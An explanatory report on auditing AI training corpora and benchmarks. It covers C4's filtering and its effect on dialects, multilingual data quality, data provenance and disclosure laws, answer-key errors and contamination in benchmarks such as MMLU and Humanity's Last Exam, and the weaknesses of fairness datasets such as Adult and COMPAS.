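To filter for quality, C4's makers kept only pages that a program judged to be English with at least 99% confidence. Such programs do worse on social media posts and non-standard English, so the threshold may have removed pages by people who write that way. The makers also deleted lines without a final punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and every page with a word from a list of "bad" words.

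Dodge and colleagues measured what the word list removed, using a program to guess each page's dialect. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only about 31% of the removed pages were in largely sexual clusters, and other clusters covered medicine, science or law. In a small sample of removed pages that mentioned "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

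The word list used to filter C4 was unfair, but it was probably not the main reason that C4 has so little African American English. The dialect made up 0.07% of pages after the word list was applied, and the removal rate implies that it made up only about 0.11% before. The other filters deleted about 700 million pages, compared with about 30 million for the word list, but the researchers compared dialects only before and after the word list was applied. The program they used to identify dialects was also trained on tweets, and people may write web pages in more standard English than they use on Twitter.

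Finally, developers remove duplicates. This stops a widely copied news story from counting thousands of times, but it can drastically shrink a small language's corpus if most of its pages repeat the same few texts. *FineWeb2* (2025) inspected its text in over 500 languages and found that many of the smaller collections were almost entirely from the Bible or Wikipedia. Keeping the duplicates would make these collections bigger without adding new authors.

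### Reading a sample

The simplest way to check the result is to ask speakers of each language to read some of it. This was a large project for Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) in *Quality at a Glance*. Dodge and colleagues describe an early version in which 51 volunteers who spoke 70 languages judged five multilingual corpora. Much of the text was in the wrong language or not language at all, and the problem was worse for languages with few resources.

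Recent checks have found similar problems. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used corpus of 101 languages, and judged only 42.2% of the documents to be genuine, high-quality Yiddish. The project built a new corpus instead. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026) checked corpora of Lombard, a regional language of northern Italy, and found that less than 25% of the text was usable in most samples from web-scraped corpora. A developer who counted pages by their language labels would have overestimated the coverage of both languages.

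AI agents could make such checks cheaper, and *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) applies agents to the Slovak part of FineWeb2. However, models may be poor judges of text in the languages that most need checking. When Burkert and colleagues tested more than 50 models on whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical, the best scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences. The researchers had picked hard sentences, so a model might still detect gibberish or a page in the wrong language.

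### Tracing sources, and losing them

Reading samples does not reveal where text came from or whether a developer is allowed to use it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traces datasets to their original sources. By the end of 2024 it had covered almost 4,000 public datasets of text, speech and video. The number of languages and countries represented had grown, but their shares had barely become more balanced since 2013.

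The group also studied how websites restrict crawlers, chiefly through a file called robots.txt that lists what a crawler may fetch. In the year to spring 2024, new restrictions closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the corpus.

If developers respect these restrictions, future corpora will lose carefully edited sites, such as newspapers, faster than other pages. The losses can be especially severe for small languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues mention that researchers are no longer allowed to use JW300, a collection of translated texts in many low-resource languages. State media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur part of FineWeb-2. If they stayed and the websites supplying half of the other pages withdrew, their share would rise to about 30%.

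An auditor should check whether withdrawn text has been removed. In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that Common Crawl's archives still held articles from publishers that had asked for their removal. Common Crawl defended its conduct in a published reply.

### Inferring group shares from a model's answers

When a developer won't disclose its training data, an auditor can look for traces of the data in the model. One clue is the tokeniser, which cuts text into pieces before the model processes it. Developers usually build the tokeniser from sample text, so if it cuts text in a language into unusually many pieces, that language was probably rare in the sample.

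Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022), in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, propose a statistical test for whether a group is under-represented in a training set. The auditor needs to be able to send the model many inputs, and has to know the training method and roughly how many records the developer used. The auditor also needs separate data with the right mix of groups. The test has four steps:

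1. Train a comparison model on data with the right mix.
2. Run both models on the same kind of test records and train a simple classifier to tell them apart by their accuracy on batches of records.
3. Measure how often this classifier is right for each group, and take the difference between the groups.
4. Repeat the procedure with pairs of models that both learned from the right mix, to see what differences arise by chance. If the audited model's difference exceeds 90% of these, suspect under-representation.

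The method relies on overfitting, meaning that a model is more accurate on records that resemble its training examples. In a simplified version of the test, the classifier's accuracy is

½ + ½ (a − b)(f − g)

where a is a model's accuracy on records close to a training example and b is its accuracy on other records. The fraction of test records that are close to a training example is f for the audited model and g for the comparison model.

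Suppose that a is 95%, b is 80% and g is 50% for both groups. If f is 70% for the over-represented group and 30% for the other, the classifier is right 51.5% of the time for the first group and 48.5% for the second. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, but the three-point difference between the groups reveals the imbalance.

Juarez and colleagues tested the method on models that predicted doses of the drug warfarin or people's incomes. The correct mix was an even split. The table shows how often the test detected an imbalance when its false-alarm rate was 10%.

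| Actual training mix | Drug doses (White / Asian patients) | Incomes (men / women) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 100% | 98% |
| 90 / 10 | 82% | 80% |
| 80 / 20 | 38% | 41% |
| 70 / 30 | 24% | 24% |
| 60 / 40 | 12% | 15% |

The test works well when a group is almost absent and is close to useless for mild imbalances. An alarm can also be misleading if few models have a problem. Suppose 20 of 100 models have an 80/20 mix and the rest are balanced. The test would flag about eight of the 20 and eight of the other 80, so half of its alarms would be false.

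A simpler audit would compare accuracy across groups and assume that the group with more errors was under-represented. With a 90/10 mix, the income model was slightly more accurate for women, so this approach would have wrongly identified men as the under-represented group. But on one collection of faces, when the training set had no non-white faces, the accuracy gap revealed the problem 99% of the time and the new test 64% of the time. An auditor should probably try both.

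A dataset can pass the test even if the members of each group are not typical of it, because the method assumes that only the groups' shares are wrong. When the researchers changed the source of the faces but kept the shares of young and old people equal, the test raised no more alarms than expected by chance. It would therefore be a poor way to discover that all of group C's photographs were arrest photographs.

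These experiments used small models with 600 to 44,000 training records per model. Applying the method to a large language model would mean training comparable models from scratch, probably many times, which few auditors could afford. Auditors would also have to define the right mix of the world's text and know how the developer trained the model at every later stage.

### What developers must publish

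European and Californian laws now require developers to disclose some information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models must publish a summary of the training content. This requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the names of large public datasets, the crawlers used and the period of collection. It also covers whether the provider used licensed, user or synthetic data, and includes a general description of the languages. Most providers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content.

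An auditor could look up the listed domains in Common Crawl and estimate which countries and kinds of publisher supplied the text, much as Dodge and colleagues did for C4. But small communities' websites are likely to be among the 90% of domains not listed. The template also does not require exact amounts. For text, a provider can tick a box for "1 billion to 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), and the top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom.

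California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 to generative AI systems offered to people in the state. Developers must post a high-level summary that covers the sources or owners of their datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted works. They must also describe any cleaning and say when they collected the data. The law does not require them to disclose the share of any language or group, or what the filters removed. A developer could comply with both laws without giving an auditor enough information to calculate any of the shares in the table of languages.

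Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting where the text in a web corpus came from, what it contains, and what the makers excluded. Publishing the number of pages in each language before and after every filter would reveal no copyrighted text and help auditors more than a list of large websites.

### Whether later training makes the original mix unimportant

Some developers might argue that the original mix of training data no longer matters much. Even 0.01% of a corpus of ten trillion words is a billion words, and a large model can apply what it learns in one language to others. Developers can also improve a model's performance in its weaker languages later, through fine-tuning and human ratings.

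*M-GATE* partly supports this view. Burkert and colleagues at the translation company RWS had models translate English texts into 29 languages and back again, then used three AI judges to compare the results with the originals. Models did much worse on languages with little web text, but the gap was narrowing with successive releases. They also note that all the leading laboratories do dedicated work on Arabic and Korean, even though both languages have smaller shares of Common Crawl than Czech.

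But the original mix still predicts performance well. The correlation between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl was 0.86, so the share accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in quality between languages. Some of that variation may have other causes, since languages with little web text also tend to get less attention in later training. The study left out languages without a settled written standard, such as Kurdish, so it provides little evidence about some of the speakers whom models may serve worst.

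Later training can correct an imbalance only if its data are better balanced, but public datasets seem even more skewed. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined the datasets on Hugging Face. English-only datasets made up 57.4% of the volume, whereas English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl pages. They also made up 79.4% of all downloads, but only 67.6% of those in November 2025, when multilingual datasets were gaining ground. Large companies also commission private data, which could be more balanced.

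A developer could greatly improve a model's Uyghur with a few thousand good translations, but the model might still repeat views it had learned from a corpus in which state media supplied more than one page in six. To check, an auditor could ask the model about disputed subjects in Uyghur and in other languages, and have bilingual speakers compare the answers.

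## Whether accuracy benchmarks can be trusted

If a learner takes a written driving test twice in a week and scores 90% and then 60%, the test lacks reliability, because repeating the measurement gives a different result. If the learner scores 90% both times but can't steer, the test consistently measures knowledge of the rules but lacks construct validity as a test of driving.

An auditor who can't see a model's training data has to rely heavily on benchmarks, which can be unreliable. The simplest threat to their reliability is chance, since a model's score depends partly on which questions are in the test. On 500 questions, a model that is right 90% of the time has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Yet *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, found that only 16.0% used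 uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

### Wrong answers in the key

Suppose that a fraction w of a test's questions have the wrong answer in the key. A model gets a fraction a of the other questions right, and on the faulty questions it happens to match the key's mistake a fraction m of the time. Then

score = (1 − w)a + wm

If w, the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, is 6%, a perfect model scores 94% because it never matches a wrong answer. A model that gets only 97% of the valid questions right but matches half of the wrong answers scores 94.2%. Differences of about a point near the top of such a test therefore mean very little.

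About 6% of the labels in a benchmark's test set can realistically be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged labels that disagreed with a model's predictions, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged item (or a sample, in the two largest sets). The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for the sketches of QuickDraw, and was about 6% for ImageNet. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels that the program hadn't flagged.

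Later checks of language-model tests found similar or worse problems. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-examine 100 questions from each subject, and they estimated that 6.49% of the whole test was faulty. The rate in virology was 57%. Some questions had no correct option or several, and others referred to a passage that was missing.

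When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first among the ten models ranked both before and after. They report a rise from 16th to first, which overstates the change because their first ranking included more models than the second. Only 43 valid questions remained, so the gap between the best and worst of the ten was about three questions.

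Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions, did worse still. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 questions as released. They revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. About half of the questions that failed still had a valid answer, and some needed repairs only to the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score. But on questions where the researchers changed the question or its answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%.

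Mistakes also spread from one benchmark to the next, because 42.6% of the benchmarks in the 2025 review reused data from older ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) looks for inherited mistakes with a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers from the same answers. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest.

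### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, were in a model's training data. A model that solves 70% of new questions and has memorised the answers to 30% of the test scores 79%.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can help to expose models that have already seen the test, because a model that memorised the key may repeat them. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the valid ones, which suggests that they had memorised the key. Land compared reward models, which developers use to grade other models' answers during training. One agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the test, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to that kind of test.

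The usual direct check for whether models have already seen a test's questions is to write new ones of the same type. Bean and colleagues cite work that did this for GSM8K, a test of primary-school mathematics, and found that performance dropped significantly on the new questions. Searching the web for the test questions takes less effort, but even the best combination of search engine and model in *BenchMarker* (2026) missed many that were online. Of the questions it flagged as online, 86% were. Questions from real exams were online more often than questions written for AI tests, but they also had far fewer writing errors, so a benchmark maker may have to accept one problem to avoid the other.

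Some leaks are too small to matter. The makers of EU20, a translated test, accidentally drew worked examples from the test questions in one of its parts. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) calculated that a question would appear among its own examples about 0.1% of the time, which could raise a score by at most 0.08 points.

A popular benchmark can lose its value even if none of its questions leak. Developers keep the methods that raise their scores on it, so over the years their models come to suit the benchmark.

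### Whose knowledge the questions test

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that could be asked, and its makers often take the ones that are easiest to get. Of the 445 benchmarks in the review, 12.3% came entirely from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% came partly from them. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

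MMLU came from English-language sources, many of them American, and one of its subjects asks about right and wrong by "moral standards in the US". Developers have translated it into dozens of languages to test models worldwide. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked 200 annotators to review 2,850 MMLU questions. The annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The proportion ranged from about 3% in science and mathematics to 68% in the humanities. Of the questions about a region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe, and 73.9% of those about Western culture required knowledge of the United States.

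The researchers then ranked 14 models on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest, and compared both rankings with the one from the full sample. Averaged over the languages, there were 5.7 changes of rank on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the others. This difference is weaker evidence of cultural bias than it looks, because the other questions make up 72% of the full sample and their ranking was bound to resemble it. The sensitive questions are also mostly from the humanities, and some models may simply be better at the humanities.

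Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, later ranked 29 models on both kinds of question in translated versions of MMLU and found hardly any difference between the rankings. The Kendall correlation was 0.91 to 0.94, so about 96% of model pairs came out in the same order. Many of those pairs were easy to rank because the models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion. Together the two studies suggest that American content can reorder models with similar scores but rarely moves a weak model above a strong one. American content is a more serious problem for anyone who uses the score to measure what a model knows about Nigeria.

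Translating a benchmark can introduce errors. Reviewers for Global MMLU edited 36.9% of the machine translations they checked. In EU20, 327 of the 10,042 questions in one test had at least one translation with blank answer options. An automatic measure of translation quality gave German a typical score of about 0.87 and Latvian 0.75, so a model's lower accuracy in Latvian may be partly due to poorer translation. Machine translation can also raise a model's score. GPT-4o did better on machine-translated Yoruba questions than on ones translated by people, and Singh and colleagues suspect it learned Yoruba largely from machine translations.

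Some benchmark makers now base their questions on local sources. *MSQA* (2026) has 1,064 questions across 11 language groups, and each question draws on evidence from the culture concerned.

### The prompt and the grading software

Two teams can run the same test on the same model and get different scores. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K as run in HELM, a public collection of tests with shared software. About 30 were invalid. One had a wrong answer in the key, one was ambiguous, and the other 28 had grading faults, which can arise when software fails to recognise a correct answer that is written differently from the key.

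Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, came across more such faults when they ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Fourteen of the benchmarks and three of the models also had published results from HELM, which shows a model some worked examples before each question. Desai and colleagues showed none. The two sets of results agreed fairly well on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the average was only 0.25 on the other four. Desai and colleagues had picked out those four because the rankings disagreed, so the contrast proves little by itself, but the models' answers confirmed the problem. On one bracket-matching test, a large model gave no answer that the software could grade.

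The instructions for bAbI, another of the four, require a one-word answer. But the correct answer to 52 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions is a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that follows the instructions can't score above 94.8%, and 47 of the models got all 52 questions wrong.

### Tests that measure something else

A test can have a perfect key, fresh questions and careful grading, and still not measure what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but that almost half of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is an example. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. (When two reviewers coded the same paper their agreement was only moderate, so these percentages are approximate. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves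 out tests that companies published without peer review.)

In their review, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of primary-school mathematics. Using the score as evidence of logical reasoning is a problem, because the questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a single score can't separate the three skills.

Desai and colleagues looked for such mismatches with two checks from psychology. Convergent validity means that tests of the same quality agree, so two French tests should rank a class in much the same order. Discriminant validity means that tests of different qualities agree less, so a French test and a swimming test should not give the same ranking.

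They labelled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure, such as knowledge, reasoning or refusal (turning down harmful requests). They dropped the four benchmarks with formatting problems and four more on which the best model barely beat the median one. One of those was IMDB, a set of film reviews for which Northcutt and colleagues had found that 2.9% of the labels were wrong. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated how closely the two rankings of the models agreed.

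Tests of knowledge, reasoning and comprehension generally agreed with other tests of the same ability but did not separate clearly from tests of different abilities. Reasoning tests, for example, often agreed with knowledge tests as well as they did with each other. Among safety tests, many pairs of refusal tests, and many pairs of bias tests, had correlations near zero or negative, so a model's ranking depended on which test was used. Refusal tests did separate clearly from tests of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), and models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other.

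The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, and DecodingTrust-Fair agreed more closely with knowledge tests. In a regression, sharing a format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept.

The 53 models varied greatly in size, and stronger models tend to do better at everything. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for this, which could make knowledge and reasoning scores rise together, just as shoe size and reading ability both increase with age among pupils aged 5 to 15. Their results show that these benchmarks can't distinguish knowledge from reasoning across such a mixed set of models, but the two may still differ. Low agreement between safety tests may also reflect how broad the concept of safety is, since a model can be careful about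 weapons and careless about medical advice.

### When the check itself is wrong

Another way to check a benchmark is to alter its questions. A good benchmark's score should stay the same when only the wording changes, and should change when the correct answer changes. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tried this with two models and five safety benchmarks, using 200 questions from each benchmark, and recorded every mistake in their own work.

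| Fault | What happened | What a reader could have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that never reached the model | The scoring program ignored every change to the style of the answer labels on two tests | The score is perfectly stable |
| Unreadable answers | The program could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong | The model is usually wrong |
| Scoring that reversed the test | A stereotype test counted stereotyped choices as correct, and a model scored 0.99 | The model is almost perfectly fair |
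| Broken error bars | The program resampled original and altered questions separately instead of in pairs | The result is more or less certain than it is |
| One yardstick for different tests | The measure rewarded changed answers, even on a test where a fair model should not change them | A fair model's test is broken |

While repairing one fault, Li and colleagues introduced another. Their new scoring program checked only the 50 most likely next words, which usually did not include the two words it needed. Whenever those words were missing, the program gave the same default answer, so rewording the questions appeared to have no effect. They noticed the fault only when they looked at the raw probabilities.

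None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six of the checks now recommended, and none could have, since two were still only proposals. The study is too small to show how common such faults are, but each fault found had produced a number that looked fit to publish.

### Auditing a benchmark before relying on it

An auditor can combine the checklist of Bean and colleagues with the safeguards of Li and colleagues, roughly in this order:

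1. Write down the decision that depends on the score, the people it affects, and what the test is supposed to measure. If the test measures something else, find another one.
2. Trace the questions to their original source, through any older benchmarks, and compare their subjects, countries and languages with the intended use.
3. Ask two experts to answer about 200 randomly chosen questions without seeing the key, then investigate every disagreement. If 12 questions turn out to be faulty, the error rate is 6%, give or take 3 points.
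4. Read a sample of raw answers from each model next to the grades they received. Li and colleagues want software that extracts answers from free text to manage at least 95% of them.
5. Reword some questions and shuffle the answer options, and confirm that the changes are in the text that the model received.
6. Search for the questions online, and write new ones of the same kind to see whether scores fall.
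7. Compare models on the same questions, with a margin of error.
8. Check that the score agrees with other tests of the same quality more than with tests of different ones, and if possible with how well models do in real use.
9. Publish the results with a log of every fault, including how it changed the score and whether a repair caused it.

The seventh step depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and the first alone is right on 60 and the second alone on 40. The first leads by 2 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(60 + 40) / 1,000, or 2 points, so that lead could just about be luck.

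The third step is the most expensive, and a language model can help with it. When a model reviewed the GSM8K questions, 98% of those it flagged as invalid were invalid. People still have to settle the hard cases and should check a sample of the questions the model passed.

### When a flawed test still ranks models correctly

Few benchmarks would pass all nine steps. Their defenders can reply that developers mostly need to know which of several models is better, and that a flawed test is often good enough for that. Similarly, a ruler missing its first centimetre gives the wrong height for everyone but still ranks people in the right order.

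There is good evidence for this. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another set of photographs, left the ranking of models unchanged. The repair of Humanity's Last Exam was far more drastic, and it didn't change the order of these seven models either:

| Model | Original score | Score after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
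| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The distances between models did change. DeepSeek was 5.1 points behind Qwen before the repairs and 1.8 points behind afterwards. (Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and they used language models to help find and fix the errors.)

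By the formula for wrong keys, the better model stays ahead as long as its lead on the valid questions is greater than w/(1 − w) times the other model's advantage in matching mistakes, where w is the share of the key that is wrong. If 6% of the key is wrong and the weaker model matches its mistakes 40 points more often, as Land's suspicious reward model did, the better one needs a lead of about 2.6 points. If both match the mistakes equally often, any lead is enough, apart from chance. Wrong keys are therefore fairly harmless when they affect all models alike, but contamination is dangerous because it usually affects some models more than others. Northcutt and colleagues also found that larger image models reproduced wrong labels more often than smaller ones. They estimated that a 6% rise in mislabelled images would have been enough to put the worse of two ImageNet models ahead.

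A benchmark's questions must also resemble the task the model will be used for. Thellmann and colleagues compared how models ranked on a Swedish translation of MMLU and on Swedish university entrance and professional exams. About 94% of pairs of models came out in the same order, and the top five were identical. When they compared translated MMLU with a test of facts about Sweden, only about 75% of pairs came out in the same order. Some of the difference may be due to format, since the facts test was the only one without multiple-choice answers. Even so, a developer choosing a model to answer questions about Swedish public life should not rely on translated MMLU.

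A correct ranking still doesn't show whether the best model is good enough, or for whom. Suppose one model makes errors on 8% of people in groups A and B of the invented city and 28% of people in group C, while another makes errors on 9% and 12%. A perfectly reliable test on a random sample of the city would rank the first model higher, with an average error of 9.0% against 9.15%, although it fails people from group C more than twice as often as the second.

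## Whether fairness benchmarks measure fairness

A model can have the best overall score and still perform poorly for one group, so auditors also use tests designed to detect unfairness. Many compare a model's results between groups, while others check for stereotypes in a language model's answers.

To compare groups, an auditor needs test records from each group and must know which group each person belongs to. The simplest measure is the accuracy gap between groups. Researchers also compare how often a model gives each group a favourable answer, such as approval for a loan. They can count everyone (the statistical parity gap) or only the people who should have been approved according to the answer key (the equal opportunity gap).

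Stereotype tests need no records of real people. One item in the test set of Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, describes a nurse who has just finished a night shift. It can continue "She was exhausted from caring for patients all night" or with the same sentence about a man. The researcher doesn't ask the model anything, but calculates how probable the model finds each continuation:

score = s / (s + a)

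Here s is the model's average probability per token for the stereotyped continuation, and a is its average for the other continuation. If s is 0.06 and a is 0.04, the score is 0.6. A score of 0.5 means the model has no preference. StereoSet, a widely used test of this type, only counts the items on which the model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability, and treats 50% as ideal.

Other stereotype tests consist of questions. In an example from the BBQ benchmark, cited by Desai and colleagues, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that picks John loses a point.

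### What 100 records can show

Suppose that the developer in the invented city tests a model on 100 people from group C and it is wrong about 10 of them. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 5.9 percentage points

so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 865 people.

This formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a model makes no errors on 20 people, the formula gives a margin of zero. *meval* (2025), which presents software for comparing a model's performance across groups, uses the Wilson interval for measures such as accuracy. For those 20 people, the Wilson interval would allow for a true error rate of up to 16%.

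Chance distorts an audit's result more when the audit reports the gap between its best and worst groups. Suppose there are 20 groups with 100 test records each, and the model's true error rate is 10% for all of them. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 11 points between the best and worst results. Intersectional groups often have far fewer than 100 records, as in FHIBE.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises the common practice of calculating one figure per group and comparing it with a fixed threshold. A popular example is the four-fifths rule, which requires each group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. Such rules raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps between large ones. A bank that approved 50% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 42% of 10,000 from another would pass,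 although the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ferrara recommends using statistical tests suited to each group's size and calculating the smallest gap that the data could reveal.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on this work with a score that counts only the part of a gap that exceeds the margin of error. If a model is wrong about 18% of 100 people from C and 10% of a large number of others, the gap is 8 points and the margin is about 7.5, so the gap counts as about half a point. With 2,000 people from C, the same gap would count as about 6 points. This prevents false alarms, but a developer could get a perfect score by testing too few people for any gap to exceed the margin. The score is safe to publish only alongside the smallest gap the test could have detected.

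### When the answer key is worse for one group

Larger samples don't help if the answer key is wrong more often for one group. Suppose the key is wrong for 15% of group C and 5% of group A. A model that is right about everyone would be marked wrong on those people, so it would appear 10 percentage points less accurate on C. A model that had learned the key's mistakes would appear perfect on both groups.

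The statistical parity gap avoids this problem because it doesn't use the key. But a model can approve the same share of each group and still pick the wrong people in one of them.

Biased reference labels are a particular risk in medical imaging, where experts' time is expensive and software often helps to outline organs. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) warns that many datasets have such partly automatic labels. According to *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), models that learn from these labels cope well with random errors but are sensitive to even modest levels of systematic error, such as errors that affect one group in particular. In a test set, systematic errors can make a gap between groups look bigger or smaller than it is.

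*False Confidence* (2026) found a subtler problem in neck scans. A model's outlines of the vertebrae in 76 test images had an overlap score of about 0.89 with experts' outlines, where 1 is a perfect match, but about 0.97 with outlines made by software. The software and the model had both learned partly from the same experts' work, so they resembled each other more than either resembled the truth. When the model was scored against the software's outlines, its scores also varied much less between patients of similar age, and a difference of 0.6 points between age groups became statistically significant, though it was too small to matter to any patient. An auditor who reported only the significance test would have announced a bias, so the paper recommends also reporting the size of the gap.

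Random errors in the test labels can also affect groups differently. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) reversed up to 30% of the test labels at random and left the models unchanged. They then measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match actual outcomes. In every dataset, measured calibration changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. One likely reason is that a few wrong labels matter more in a small group.

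### Adult and its income threshold

When researchers invent a method for making models fairer, they usually test it on a few public datasets. The best known is Adult, which comes from a 1994 US Census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Adult is free and records race and sex. More than 300 papers had used it by 2021, so researchers could easily compare a new method with older ones.

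Ding and colleagues (2021) showed in *Retiring Adult* that the $50,000 income threshold distorts the results. About 76% of people earned less than that, compared with 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A program that predicted an income below the threshold for everybody would therefore be 76% accurate overall, 88% for Black people and 89% for women. It would seem to favour both groups in a comparison of accuracy, although it would miss every high earner in them. Real models trained on Adult also tend to be more accurate for Black people and women.

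Ding and colleagues offered a replacement called Folktables, which uses newer census surveys. Its five standard tasks cover income, employment, public health insurance, travel time to work and moving house. Researchers can choose the state and year, and check whether a result holds in more than one place. The Californian records in Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's sampling experiment match one of these tasks.

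### COMPAS and the difference between arrest and crime

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica published its investigation "Machine Bias" and released the records behind it, which Asudeh and colleagues later searched for gaps in coverage. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains how these records became a standard test. They were free, listed people's race, and came from a real and famous case. Computer scientists sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment after reviewers criticise their paper, and a dataset they can simply download makes that easier. Once an influential paper had used COMPAS, later authors risked rejection if they left it out.

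The most serious fault is in the label, which records whether the police arrested someone again rather than whether the person committed another crime. Suppose that 40% of defendants from each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but the police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one and 30% in the other. The re-arrest rates are then 24% and 12%. A model that predicted re-arrest accurately would rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and a benchmark that treated the labels as correct would not detect the error.

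Bao and colleagues list other problems. The scores are meant for decisions before trial, but the records include arrests up to two years later, by which time the case may have closed. The dataset makers followed people for different lengths of time depending on whether the police had arrested them again. The race column lists "Hispanic" as a race and has no category for Pacific Islanders. Such datasets generally show re-arrests only for people who were free to be arrested, so they provide little information about defendants whom judges kept in jail.

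Researchers unfamiliar with the courts can also misread the labels. Some papers have treated "high risk" as the outcome a defendant would want, because the dataset codes it as the positive label. Bao and colleagues advise against using criminal justice data as an all-purpose benchmark. They suggest that researchers who only need to demonstrate a method use well-designed simulations, in which they know the truth.

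### Old datasets in new papers

Researchers still use both datasets despite these criticisms. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found Adult in 48 studies, the loan records of German Credit in 37, and COMPAS in 30. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared methods for reducing bias on only these three datasets. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) used 36 datasets, including Adult and three versions of COMPAS alongside all five tasks from Folktables, the proposed replacement for Adult.

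The records in German Credit date from the 1970s and include too many bad loans. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) acknowledges both problems but uses the dataset partly because, unlike Adult and COMPAS, it comes with a single real-world task.

The choice of dataset matters less in some studies than in others. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses Adult and COMPAS partly to illustrate a mathematical identity, which doesn't depend on whether the labels are right. Using these datasets to decide which method a bank should adopt is much riskier.

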